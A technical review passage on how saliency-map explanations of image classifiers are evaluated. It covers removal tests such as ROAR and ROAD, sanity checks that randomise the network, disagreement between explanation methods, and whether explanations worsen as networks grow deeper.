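ROAR's results are weaker evidence against integrated gradients than they seem, because ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data and the original network uses only x1. A correct explanation ranks x1 first. When the investigator removes x1, the new network learns to use x2 and loses no accuracy, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and recommend removing different proportions of the features, since accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant copies are gone.

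#### A preference for blurry maps

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also used ROAR, on CIFAR-10's small images. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP (a SHAP variant for deep networks), accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM benefited from its smooth maps, and the gap closed when they smoothed their own.

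Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, confirmed that the shape of the removed area strongly affects retrained accuracy. They removed half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs, without using any network to choose the pixels. Retrained accuracy was 71.0% when they removed scattered pixels but only 28.2% when they removed a single rectangle. They then blurred the maps from several explanation methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another smoothing filter improved it in 74.

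A map with no information about the network can provably get a better ROAR score than an informative one. Suppose an image has two random pixels and its label always equals the first. One method correctly identifies which pixel each network relies on, even when it is the useless second pixel. A fixed map that always ranks the first pixel highest is the same for every network, but it gets the best possible ROAR score because removing that pixel destroys all information about the label.

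#### Information in the shape of the gap

Removing what an explanation marks can also reveal the answer. Rong and colleagues describe a task in which a network classifies images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation marks the object, so the investigator removes it. The retrained network can then infer the answer from the position of the gap, so accuracy stays high and the good explanation scores poorly.

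ROAD (RemOve And Debias) replaces removed pixels with noisy values estimated from the surrounding pixels, which makes the outline of the removed area hard to detect. It ranks explanation methods more consistently across removal orders, and it reduces computation by up to 99% because it needs no retraining. But blurry maps still tend to score better. Song and colleagues found that their two smoothing filters improved the ROAD score in 76 and 78 of 81 comparisons.

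### Localisation scores

A localisation score compares the map with a region that people have marked, usually the object named by the label. One version is

score = attribution inside the region / total attribution

One test scores an explanation by the share of its positive attribution that falls on the object. If the positive attributions for a picture of a dog add up to 8 and those on the dog add up to 6, the score is 0.75. The score also depends on the object's size, so if the dog fills 40% of the picture, a map that gives every pixel the same positive value scores 0.4. A simpler version, the pointing game, checks only whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies on the object.

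Localisation scores assume that the network relies on the object. If it recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and scores close to zero. A low score may therefore mean that the explanation is wrong or that the network relies on the background, and we can't tell which from the score alone. A map that always highlights the middle of the picture would do well on most photographs, because photographers tend to put the subject there. Unless we know what the network uses, localisation measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

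### Tasks with a known answer

Researchers can test an explanation by designing a task that a network can solve only by using a particular part of the image. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) paired small photographs from two groups of classes, one including espresso and the other including baboons. The correct label was always the class of the photograph from the first group, which could be on either side. A network that reached about 77% accuracy must have used that photograph, since the other one gave no clue to the label. In the paper's examples, maps from both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso and not the baboon.

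Another engineered task gave a less favourable result. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs with captions, varying the amount of noise in the captions. The networks relied much more on the photograph than on the caption in every case, but the saliency maps did not make this clear. Success on one engineered task therefore doesn't guarantee success on another. Such tasks also show only which region the network needs, not whether a map divides the credit correctly among the pixels inside it.

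### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, altered the network instead of the image. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when someone replaces the learned weights with random ones. They ran this parameter randomisation test in two ways:

- Cascading: randomise the last layer, then the last two, and so on back to the first, comparing the new map with the original at each step.
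- Independent: randomise one layer at a time and leave the others as they were.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes a separate test, in which networks were trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised them. These networks predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new images. If a saliency map looks the same for such a network as for one trained on the true labels, it can't be explaining a relationship between images and their true labels.

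"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, whose weights it randomised in 17 stages, and smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing. It compared maps with four measures: the rank correlation of the signed pixel scores; the rank correlation of their absolute values; the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images; and the similarity of edge directions.

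| Method | Weights randomised from the last layer backwards | Labels randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes, although SSIM stays high | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit still gets positive scores |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Signed correlation falls to about zero, but the other three measures stay high | Signs change, but the digit remains visible |

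Randomising one layer at a time gave similar results. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Integrated gradients and gradient times input passed or failed depending on whether the measure took the sign into account.

A gradient-times-input map can look much the same after the network's weights are randomized, because the image itself supplies much of the visible structure. For example, if five pixels have brightnesses of 0, 0, 9, 8 and 0, random gradients of 0.3, -1.2, 0.7, -0.4 and 1.1 give scores of 0, 0, 6.3, -3.2 and 0. A second random set of -0.8, 0.5, -0.6, 0.9 and 0.2 gives 0, 0, -5.4, 7.2 and 0. Both maps highlight the two bright pixels, but every nonzero score has changed sign. If the software displays absolute values, the two maps will look nearly the same.

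Convolutional layers can also make edges visible in a saliency map without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one convolutional layer, in which a pixel's gradient depends on which nearby ReLUs are on. That pattern is constant in a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the map shows the edges. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces images that closely resemble some saliency maps. Guided backpropagation's rule for ReLUs partly reconstructs the input image, whatever the later layers have learned.

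### Replies to the randomisation tests

#### The sign of the scores

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites an early reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who showed that integrated gradients passes the randomization test if the test keeps the signs of the scores. This is a good defence of the method, since positive and negative scores mean opposite things. It doesn't answer the warning about visual inspection, because a user who looks at a heatmap of absolute values still won't notice the difference.

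#### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld argue that the outcome of comparing a trained network's saliency map with a random network's depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even a random network's map may highlight it. Highlighting the digit is also correct for the trained network, so the two maps can match even when the method is sensitive to the network.

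Yona and Greenfeld made a task where the correct map for a trained network should look different from the map for a random one. They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect whether the bottom half was missing. For a complete digit, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this network and a random one, so it passed the modified test. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful explanation must depend on the network, but they doubt that the test can separate good methods from bad ones, because both methods they examined pass once the task is suitable.

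Their result leaves some doubt about guided backpropagation. They compared trained networks with completely random ones, so every layer differed, and changes in the early layers alone might account for the different maps. Adebayo and colleagues' cascading test randomises the later layers first, and doing so left guided backpropagation's maps unchanged. A method could therefore pass the modified test while ignoring what the later layers have learned.

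#### Passing by competition

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) modifies gradient times input so that it passes those checks. The modified method computes a map for every class. It keeps a pixel's positive score only if the chosen class has the highest score for that pixel, and a negative score only if the chosen class has the lowest. For example, if a pixel scores 2 for the digit "3" and 5 for the digit "7", it is removed from the map for "3" because its score for "7" is higher.

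With random weights, each of k classes is equally likely to win a pixel, so the map for the chosen class keeps only about one pixel in k. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the map becomes almost blank. This shows that the new map responds to the weights, but not that it keeps the right pixels for a trained network.

#### Noise and unchanged parts of the network

Binder and colleagues object to using the test to rank methods, since random noise would come close to first place. SSIM contains the factor

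(2σAB + C) / (σA² + σB² + C)

where σAB is the covariance of the two maps, σA² and σB² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A "method" that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get an excellent score. This also favours the plain gradient, whose maps resemble noise in deep ReLU networks.

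Their second objection is that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after randomisation. They kept the first 12 layers of a VGG-16 network and randomised the rest. Plain areas such as grass and the surface of a lake had little relevance before and after. If the early layers don't respond to a pixel, no later layer can, whether trained or random. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another with the same number of activations, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a randomised neuron.

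Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were strongly correlated, because much of the signal bypassed that layer. The relevance-propagation map barely changed, which was correct because the network's behaviour had barely changed either.

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with a removal test, which replaced the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did poorly on the randomisation test but clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on the removal test. The removal test isn't decisive, since Song and colleagues expect the problems they found in ROAR to affect other tests of this kind.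 Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map changes at all, not to rank methods by how much it changes.

### Agreement between methods

When no single test is reliable, an investigator may hope that several methods will agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six methods on four datasets. Their simplest measure is the share of features that two explanations have in common among their top k:

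feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to be in the same position. Suppose one method lists age, prior offences and charge, and another lists prior offences, age and sex. Their feature agreement is 2/3, but their rank agreement is 0.

One of the datasets describes criminal defendants with seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that one method tended to give low ranks to features the other ranked high. Feature agreement, the share of top-five features that two methods have in common, looked better, but it can't fall below 0.6 because any two sets of five chosen from seven features share at least three. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words.

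For photographs, agreement between methods depended heavily on whether they scored superpixels or individual pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 when both scored the same superpixels. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular datasets, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, while the second measures each feature's share of the output, so their disagreement doesn't show that any of the four methods is wrong.

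Agreement between explanation methods doesn't show that an explanation is right either. At (1, 1) in the small network, four of the backward-pass methods give both inputs a score of 0. A user who took the four matching results as confirmation would wrongly conclude that the inputs don't matter. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control how much explanation methods disagree by changing how the model is trained. For a model trained this way, agreement is partly a product of the training objective, so it is no longer independent evidence.

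### How reliable are the tests?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found that researchers calculate supposedly similar measures of faithfulness in different ways, and that these differences can significantly change the results. They also borrowed measures of reliability from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. A reliable metric should rank explanation methods consistently from image to image, just as a reliable exam should rank students in much the same way whichever questions it uses. The existing metrics often ranked methods inconsistently. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) also use psychometric reliability checks in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*.

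An average over many images can hide this inconsistency. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* distinguishes the faithfulness of a method from that of an individual explanation. A doctor looking at one scan needs to know whether the map for that scan is faithful, and a good average over thousands of other scans gives only indirect evidence.

More recent work has not resolved these problems. *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns, 2025) tested saliency methods and metrics and concluded that existing metrics do not allow a fair or meaningful comparison, because each relies on its own implicit assumptions. For example, a map that highlights the whole image will score well on a metric that keeps only the highlighted pixels and measures how far the class score falls. The paper also found that the maps contain too little information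 to explain a network's accuracy, the relationship between classes or the effect of modifying an image.

### Refuting an explanation and confirming one

A test can refute an explanation only if the explanation is a definite claim. If randomising a network's later layers changes its predictions but not the map explaining them, the map can't show what those layers learned. If a network must use the espresso in an image to solve its task and the map highlights only the baboon, the map misidentifies what the network needs. Poor scores on deletion, ROAR or localisation tests are much weaker evidence against an explanation, because unfamiliar images, redundant pixels or a network that relies on the background can all produce them.

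None of these tests can confirm that a saliency map is right for a network trained on ordinary photographs. Noise can pass the randomisation test, and a fixed map can get a perfect ROAR score. Tasks with a known answer come closest, but they show only that a method found the right region in a network built for the test.

Investigators can confirm narrower claims by measuring them directly. If they divide an image into ten superpixels, 1,024 queries give the output for every combination of visible and hidden superpixels. They can then establish, for instance, that hiding a particular superpixel never changes the output, whichever others are visible. This result holds only for that image and that way of filling in the hidden superpixels. The same check on 50,176 separate pixels would take 2^50,176 queries.

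## Do explanations get worse as networks grow deeper?

Extra layers could damage an explanation in at least two ways. The gradient at one input could become unrelated to the gradients at other inputs, so that a gradient map describes only that input and not those around it. Or the backward pass could lose what the last layers computed by the time it reaches the pixels. Researchers have proved a version of each claim, but for different methods, and the proof about gradients applies only to untrained networks.

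### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied why very deep networks are hard to train. They used simple networks that turn one number into another, with random weights and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between -2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk. Raising the input switches on one neuron after another, and each adds its own weight to the gradient, so neighbouring inputs have similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradient showed what they call shattering. It looked like white noise, in which the value at one input does not help predict the value at the next.

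Counting paths through the network explains this effect. A path passes through one neuron in each layer, and it is active if all its neurons are on. The gradient is the sum, over all active paths, of the product of each path's weights. If the weights are random with a mean of zero, the products for two different paths are uncorrelated. The gradients at two inputs are therefore correlated only through the paths that are active for both.

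Suppose that each input switches on half of the N neurons in every layer, and that a quarter of the neurons are on for both inputs. This is what coin flips would produce, and Balduzzi and colleagues call such pairs typical. Over L layers, (N/2)^L paths are active for each input and (N/4)^L are active for both, so

correlation = (N/4)^L / (N/2)^L = 1/2^L

For example, three layers of four neurons have 64 paths. Eight are active for each of the two inputs, but only one is active for both, so the correlation is 1/8.

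Skip connections slow this decline because part of the signal bypasses each layer and doesn't depend on which neurons are on. Each layer then multiplies the variance of the gradient by 1 + 1 = 2 and the covariance between the gradients at two inputs by 1 + 1/2 = 3/2. After L layers, the correlation is (3/2)^L / 2^L = (3/4)^L, which still falls exponentially.

Most residual networks (networks with skip connections) also use batch normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and variance across a batch of examples. Some also multiply each layer's contribution by a small constant β. The variance then grows only in proportion to depth, as β²(L - 1) + 1, so each new layer is a smaller part of the total and reduces the correlation less than the one before. For large L, the correlation is roughly proportional to

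1 / (β√L)

This formula gives the rate of decline rather than exact values. For β = 0.1 and 100 layers, it gives 1, but the full calculation gives about 0.7. The table uses the full calculation.

| Design | 10 layers | 50 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU layers | 0.001 | 9 × 10^-16 | 8 × 10^-31 |
| Skip connections only | 0.06 | 6 × 10^-7 | 3 × 10^-13 |
| Skip connections, batch normalisation, β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
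| Skip connections, batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

A 100-layer network of the last type has better-correlated gradients than a plain network with a single layer, where the correlation is 0.5. We therefore can't tell much about shattering from depth unless we also know the network's design. Shattering can also be avoided without skip connections. Balduzzi and colleagues did this by choosing starting weights that make a network's output exactly linear before training, and could then train networks of about 200 layers.

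#### From random networks to trained ones

The theorems hold at initialisation, when the weights are still random. Balduzzi and colleagues also measured gradients on CIFAR-10 photographs in convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers, and again the gradients became noise-like much faster as depth increased in networks without skip connections. They expect shattering to decrease during training, but left its effect on training as an open problem. The formulas may therefore not hold for trained networks, which are the ones people usually want explained.

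The two images in a typical pair are also unrelated, but someone checking a saliency map is more likely to worry about nearly identical images. By the same counting argument, if in every layer a fraction c of the neurons that are on for one image are also on for the other, the correlation between the two images' gradients in a plain network is c^L. For c = 0.99, the correlation is 0.90 after 10 layers and 0.37 after 100. Nearly identical images can therefore have quite different gradients in a very deep plain network, but the correlation falls far more slowly than 1/2^L.

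Samek and colleagues ran a trained VGG-16, which has no skip connections, on consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much more quickly than the score itself. So shattering can survive training, but we can't tell from one clip and one network whether a shallower network would have done better.

### Does shattering make saliency maps noisy?

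Shattering is a difference in gradients between inputs, so it predicts that a saliency map will change from one image to a very similar one. Goh and colleagues suggest that it may also explain the bright pixels scattered across gradient maps, but this speckle is variation within a single map and can occur without shattering. A linear model with random weights has the same gradient at every input, yet its saliency map looks like static.

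In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) complained that many explanation methods rested on guesses about the cause of the noise that nobody had rigorously checked. They list three: that the scattered pixels really do matter to the network, that the gradient jumps about meaninglessly because ReLU networks are made of linear pieces, and that saturation hides the important features. They hypothesize instead that networks don't filter out irrelevant features. A patch of background still activates neurons in every layer, so the gradient there is not zero.

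To test whether saliency maps can highlight useless pixels, Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10-by-10 patch of random values and trained a network on the altered images. The patch carried no information about the label, and test accuracy hardly changed. The saliency maps were still nonzero on the patch, and Kim and colleagues conclude that such maps can be misleading.

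One could also read this result as supporting the first guess (that the noise is real) more than refuting it. The gradient is exact, so a nonzero value on the patch means that changing the patch would change the score slightly. On this reading, the map correctly shows a sensitivity that is useless for the task. Which reading is right depends on whether "irrelevant" means irrelevant to the label or to the network's output.

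Kim and colleagues also switched off hidden activations in 100 images, either on the object or on the background. Switching off object activations reduced the correct class's lead more than switching off background activations did, so the background mattered less to the decision. Judging by eye, they thought the network passed on background and object features about equally readily, but they left measuring this to future work. In maps taken from inside Inception v4, background gradients were small near the output and grew as the backward pass multiplied them through each layer. This would mean that depth contributes to the noise even if shattering is not the cause. However, they observed this in examples from one network and did not compare networks of different depths.

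Their remedy, RectGrad, passes the gradient back only through the neurons in each layer with the highest product of activation and gradient, typically the top 2%. The maps look much cleaner, but the measured advantage on the ROAR test was small. RectGrad scored 0.5385, compared with 0.5568 for the plain gradient and 0.5562 for a random ranking (lower is better).

The architecture may also add noise. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) traces some high-frequency artefacts to layers that shrink the image grid without pooling. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the attribution method.

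#### What averaging repairs

Suppose the gradient at each noisy copy of an image is a stable part plus a random part, and the random parts are independent. Averaging the gradients of n copies divides the standard deviation of the random part by √n, so 100 copies reduce it to a tenth. Goh and colleagues explain why this fails if the added noise is too small. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of the input space, so all copies in the same region have the same gradient, and averaging changes nothing unless some copies fall in different regions.

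Averaging therefore reduces speckle caused by gradients that vary between neighbouring inputs, but it can't remove speckle that all the copies share, as in the saliency map of a random linear model.

In Goh and colleagues' measurements, greater depth did not appear to make averaged maps rougher. On ResNet-152, integrated gradients had a roughness of 1.51 with a black baseline and 1.54 with a single noise image, slightly lower than on the shallower DenseNet-121. The networks also differ in design, so the comparison is only suggestive.

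### Maps that stop depending on the class

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found a different fault that affects methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rules. Under the positive-only rule of relevance propagation, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. They prove that, under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, in which all columns point in the same direction. The map therefore becomes the same for every class, apart from its overall scale.

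Suppose each layer has two neurons, and the two at the top stand for "cat" and "dog". In every layer, the first neuron passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.3 to the second. The second neuron passes 0.4 to the first neuron below and 0.6 to the second. The columns of the matrix are therefore (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6).

| Layers | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" | Difference in each entry |
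|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.5725, 0.4275 | 0.5700, 0.4300 | 0.0024 |
| 10 | 0.5714, 0.4286 | 0.5714, 0.4286 | 0.000006 |

After n layers, the maps differ by 0.3^n in each entry. With one layer, the "cat" map ranks the first input higher and the "dog" map ranks the second higher. With two or more layers, both rank the first higher.

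The columns converge because each new column is a weighted average of the old ones and so lies between them. With negative entries, a new column can lie outside that range. For example, the columns (1.2, -0.2) and (0.1, 0.9) also each add up to 1, but after n layers they differ by 1.1^n, so the two maps move apart. Real layers use different matrices, which depend on the activations, so a converged map still varies from image to image but no longer reflects the choice of class.

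#### Tests on three networks

Sixt and colleagues used 200 images to test the theory on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network and two ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The structural similarity of the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Randomising the weights from the last layer backwards separated the methods into the same two groups.

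They also started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and measured the cosine similarity between the results at successive layers. It reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified rules, including the positive-only rule, the alpha-beta rule at its most common setting (α = 2), guided backpropagation, deconvolution and RectGrad. RectGrad's clean maps therefore lose information about the later layers. Guided backpropagation and its relatives fail for a slightly different reason, since they apply a ReLU to the backward signal and are no longer simple matrix products.

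With the positive-only rule, even the six-layer network produced maps that were almost insensitive to the class. The median similarity in that network was already above 0.999999, so going from 6 layers to 50 can hardly make the maps less sensitive.

Convolutional layers can delay the convergence. A 1-by-1 convolution mixes features only within each position, so different positions can keep different amounts of relevance. Overlapping 3-by-3 convolutions spread relevance between positions. In ResNet-50, the last feature grid is only 7 by 7, so a few of these convolutions cover the whole image.

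Many users apply the basic rule in the final fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, this combination made the maps respond to changes in the later layers, but mostly by making whole areas brighter or dimmer, while the fine detail within each area stayed the same. On ResNet-50, it did not solve the problem.

#### Why DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each turn into the other, as when negative relevance passes back through a negative weight and becomes positive. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, the altered method converged like the rest. The plain gradient doesn't converge either, because it multiplies by weights of both signs. The basic relevance rule doesn't converge because it is equivalent to gradient times input in these networks. SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM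 and query-only methods don't use the modified rules.

Binder and colleagues defend relevance propagation by arguing that a faithful map may stay similar when only the later layers change. That argument doesn't apply to the random-class test, which keeps the network the same and changes only the class being explained. A converged map can still have narrower uses. Most ImageNet photographs contain one main object, and a map of whatever activates the early layers will often cover it, which may be why these methods did well when Binder and colleagues removed the highest-scoring patches. Sixt and colleagues suggest that such maps may also be adequate for detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are enough and nothing in the image supports a competing diagnosis.

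### Eleven networks on three datasets

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested whether larger networks give better explanation maps. They trained seven convolutional networks from scratch: ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers and DenseNets with 121, 169 and 201. They also fine-tuned four pretrained networks: a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and two vision transformers with 85.5 million and 302.8 million parameters. Each network learned three yes-or-no tasks, on chest X-rays of COVID patients, photographs of pets, and X-rays that might show a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). They trained each network on each task with three random seeds, for a total of 99 training runs.

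For each run they explained 200 test images with the plain gradient, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP (which averages gradients over random baselines and noisy inputs), Grad-CAM and feature permutation. Feature permutation swaps 16-by-16 patches between images and records the effect on performance. They scored the maps against regions that people had marked, in two ways:

- Rank accuracy: if the marked region has K pixels, the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that fall inside it.
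- Dual-polarity precision: the average of two shares, that of the positive attribution inside the region and that of the negative attribution outside it.

A random ranking gets a rank accuracy about equal to the share of the image that the region covers, which averages 18.1% for the COVID images, 29.7% for the pet images and 1.4% for the pneumothorax images. The table gives rank accuracy for the networks trained from scratch.

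| Network | COVID, plain gradient | COVID, Grad-CAM | Pets, plain gradient | Pets, Grad-CAM | Pneumothorax, plain gradient | Pneumothorax, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.181 | 0.181 | 0.297 | 0.297 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.283 | 0.258 | 0.337 | 0.368 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.290 | 0.219 | 0.341 | 0.360 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.288 | 0.229 | 0.331 | 0.373 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
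| ResNet-101 | 0.286 | 0.253 | 0.345 | 0.411 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.283 | 0.221 | 0.352 | 0.383 | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.296 | 0.285 | 0.351 | 0.406 | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.265 | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.368 | 0.028 | 0.017 |

On the COVID images, ResNet-101 beat the smaller ResNets in only two of ten comparisons (five methods, two scores). Those two wins are weak evidence that depth helps, because both were for dual-polarity precision, and the scores of 0.502 and 0.503 were close to the 0.5 expected from random signed attributions. Failing to beat the smaller networks doesn't always mean a decline with depth either, since the plain gradient's rank accuracy was almost the same for ResNet-18 (0.283) and ResNet-101 (0.286). On the same images, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose steadily from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201. For the vision transformers, the plain gradient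 scored lower with the larger network on all three datasets.

#### Reading the scores against chance

Cedro and Chlebus report that the pet photographs gave the best scores, but the order of the datasets changes when scores are compared with a random ranking. ResNet-18's plain gradient scores about 1.6 times the chance level on the COVID images and only about 1.1 times on the pets. DenseNet-121's pneumothorax score of 0.033 is low but more than twice the chance level. The pneumothorax scores are so close to zero that they could hardly show a decline with depth.

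Dual-polarity precision needs the same correction. Grad-CAM has no negative scores, so it can score at most 0.5, and Cedro and Chlebus give its baseline as 0. But a Grad-CAM map that spread its attribution evenly would score half the region's share of the image, or about 0.09 for COVID and 0.15 for pets. The convolutional networks trained from scratch scored between 0.107 and 0.134 on COVID and between 0.174 and 0.197 on pets, only a little above chance.

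#### The statistical tests

Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 tests for an effect of model size, one for each combination of dataset, method, score and network family. After correction for multiple testing, the differences were significant in 42 tests and not in the other 48. Of the 42, the largest network had the best score in 11, and a smaller one matched or beat it in 31.

The paper emphasises that the largest network won in only 12% of the tests. This makes large networks look worse than they are, because more than half the tests had no clear winner. Of the 42 tests that had one, the largest network won 11, or 26%. If size made no difference, the largest of four ResNets would win a quarter of the time, the largest of three DenseNets a third and the larger of two transformers half, so the largest networks did somewhat worse than chance, but not dramatically. Most of the differences were also negligible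 or small. The pretraining tests were just as mixed. Pretrained networks won 15 of the 60, networks trained from scratch matched or beat them in 15, and 30 showed no significant difference.

Larger networks weren't reliably more accurate in this study either. Nearly all of them scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on a standard measure of classification performance (AUC) for the COVID and pet tasks, and ResNet-18 did about as well as ResNet-101 on all three tasks. We can therefore learn little from these results about tasks that need the extra layers.

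#### Localisation and faithfulness

A low localisation score can mean either that the map is unfaithful or that the network relies on the background, so faithfulness and background reliance could both change with depth while the score stays level. On the pneumothorax images, Cedro and Chlebus suspect that the networks may rely on imaging artefacts or other cues outside the marked regions, which would explain the low scores even if the maps are faithful.

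Cedro and Chlebus also re-randomised ten layers of selected networks and measured how much the maps changed, from 0 (no change) to 1 (no correlation with the original). For the plain gradient, the change was 0.79 in ResNet-18 and 0.89 in ResNet-101, even though ten layers are a much smaller part of the deeper network. They take this as evidence that maps from deeper networks depend more on learned weights. But shattering would produce the same result, since a noisier gradient loses correlation more easily. We therefore can't tell from this test whether the deeper network's map is better or just less stable.

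### Depth and faithfulness in other studies

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, provide the best evidence of a decline. They divide an image into patches, delete one at a time and rank the patches by how far the class score falls. They compare this ranking with the one from the attribution map, using a rank correlation that runs from -1 to 1. For example, if the score falls by 4, 3, 2 and 1 for four patches, and the map gives those patches 5, 1, 3 and 2, the correlation is 0.4.

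Hesse and colleagues compared ResNets with 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers and a "wide" ResNet-50, which has more neurons per layer but no extra layers. They first fine-tuned each network on images, half of which had one random patch missing, so that it would be familiar with deletion. Their explanation score depends only on rankings, so it can be used to compare networks whose outputs have different scales. The deeper networks were more accurate, but their explanation scores were lower, and the scores fell more with added depth than with added width.

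The wide ResNet-50 is a useful comparison because its accuracy after fine-tuning (78.5%) was almost the same as ResNet-152's (78.8%). It also shows that robustness to missing patches can't account for the whole decline in explanation scores. A stronger network may depend less on any single patch, which would make the drops in accuracy smaller and their ranking less meaningful. When Hesse and colleagues deleted the patches that lowered accuracy most, ResNet-152 was more accurate than ResNet-18 (57.5% compared with 43.4%). But the wide ResNet-50 was about as accurate as ResNet-152, at 57.7%, and its explanation score fell less.

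The score tests one patch at a time, so it misses how patches act in combination, and it doesn't measure the effect of individual pixels within a patch. These networks also differ in parameter count, so even this study doesn't vary depth alone.

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reached a milder conclusion with a different kind of test. The researchers trained networks to give a chosen label whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of an image. They then revealed the square bit by bit and checked whether explanations covered more of it as the label's probability rose. They found that model complexity affected faithfulness less than data complexity did, and that integrated gradients and occlusion were stable across model sizes. On ResNet-18, the correlation for integrated gradients, averaged over this and two related tests, was 0.82 on handwritten digits and 0.62 on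 CIFAR-10 photographs. Larger networks are usually given harder tasks, so some of the apparent effect of depth may come from the data.

### Which methods does depth harm?

The positive-only rule and similar relevance rules give worse explanations in deeper networks because of how the rules are defined, and a few layers are enough to cause the problem. The remedy is to change the rule, since a shallower network would avoid the problem only if it had very few layers. This argument depends on multiplying matrices without negative entries, so it doesn't extend to explanations in general.

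How much depth harms the plain gradient depends on the architecture. A deep network without skip connections starts training with badly shattered gradients, and the VGG-16 example shows that gradients can remain erratic after training. Residual networks start with much better-correlated gradients, and in Cedro and Chlebus's ResNets the plain gradient located the marked regions about equally well at every depth. Hesse and colleagues' results are a reason not to infer that depth also leaves its faithfulness unaffected.

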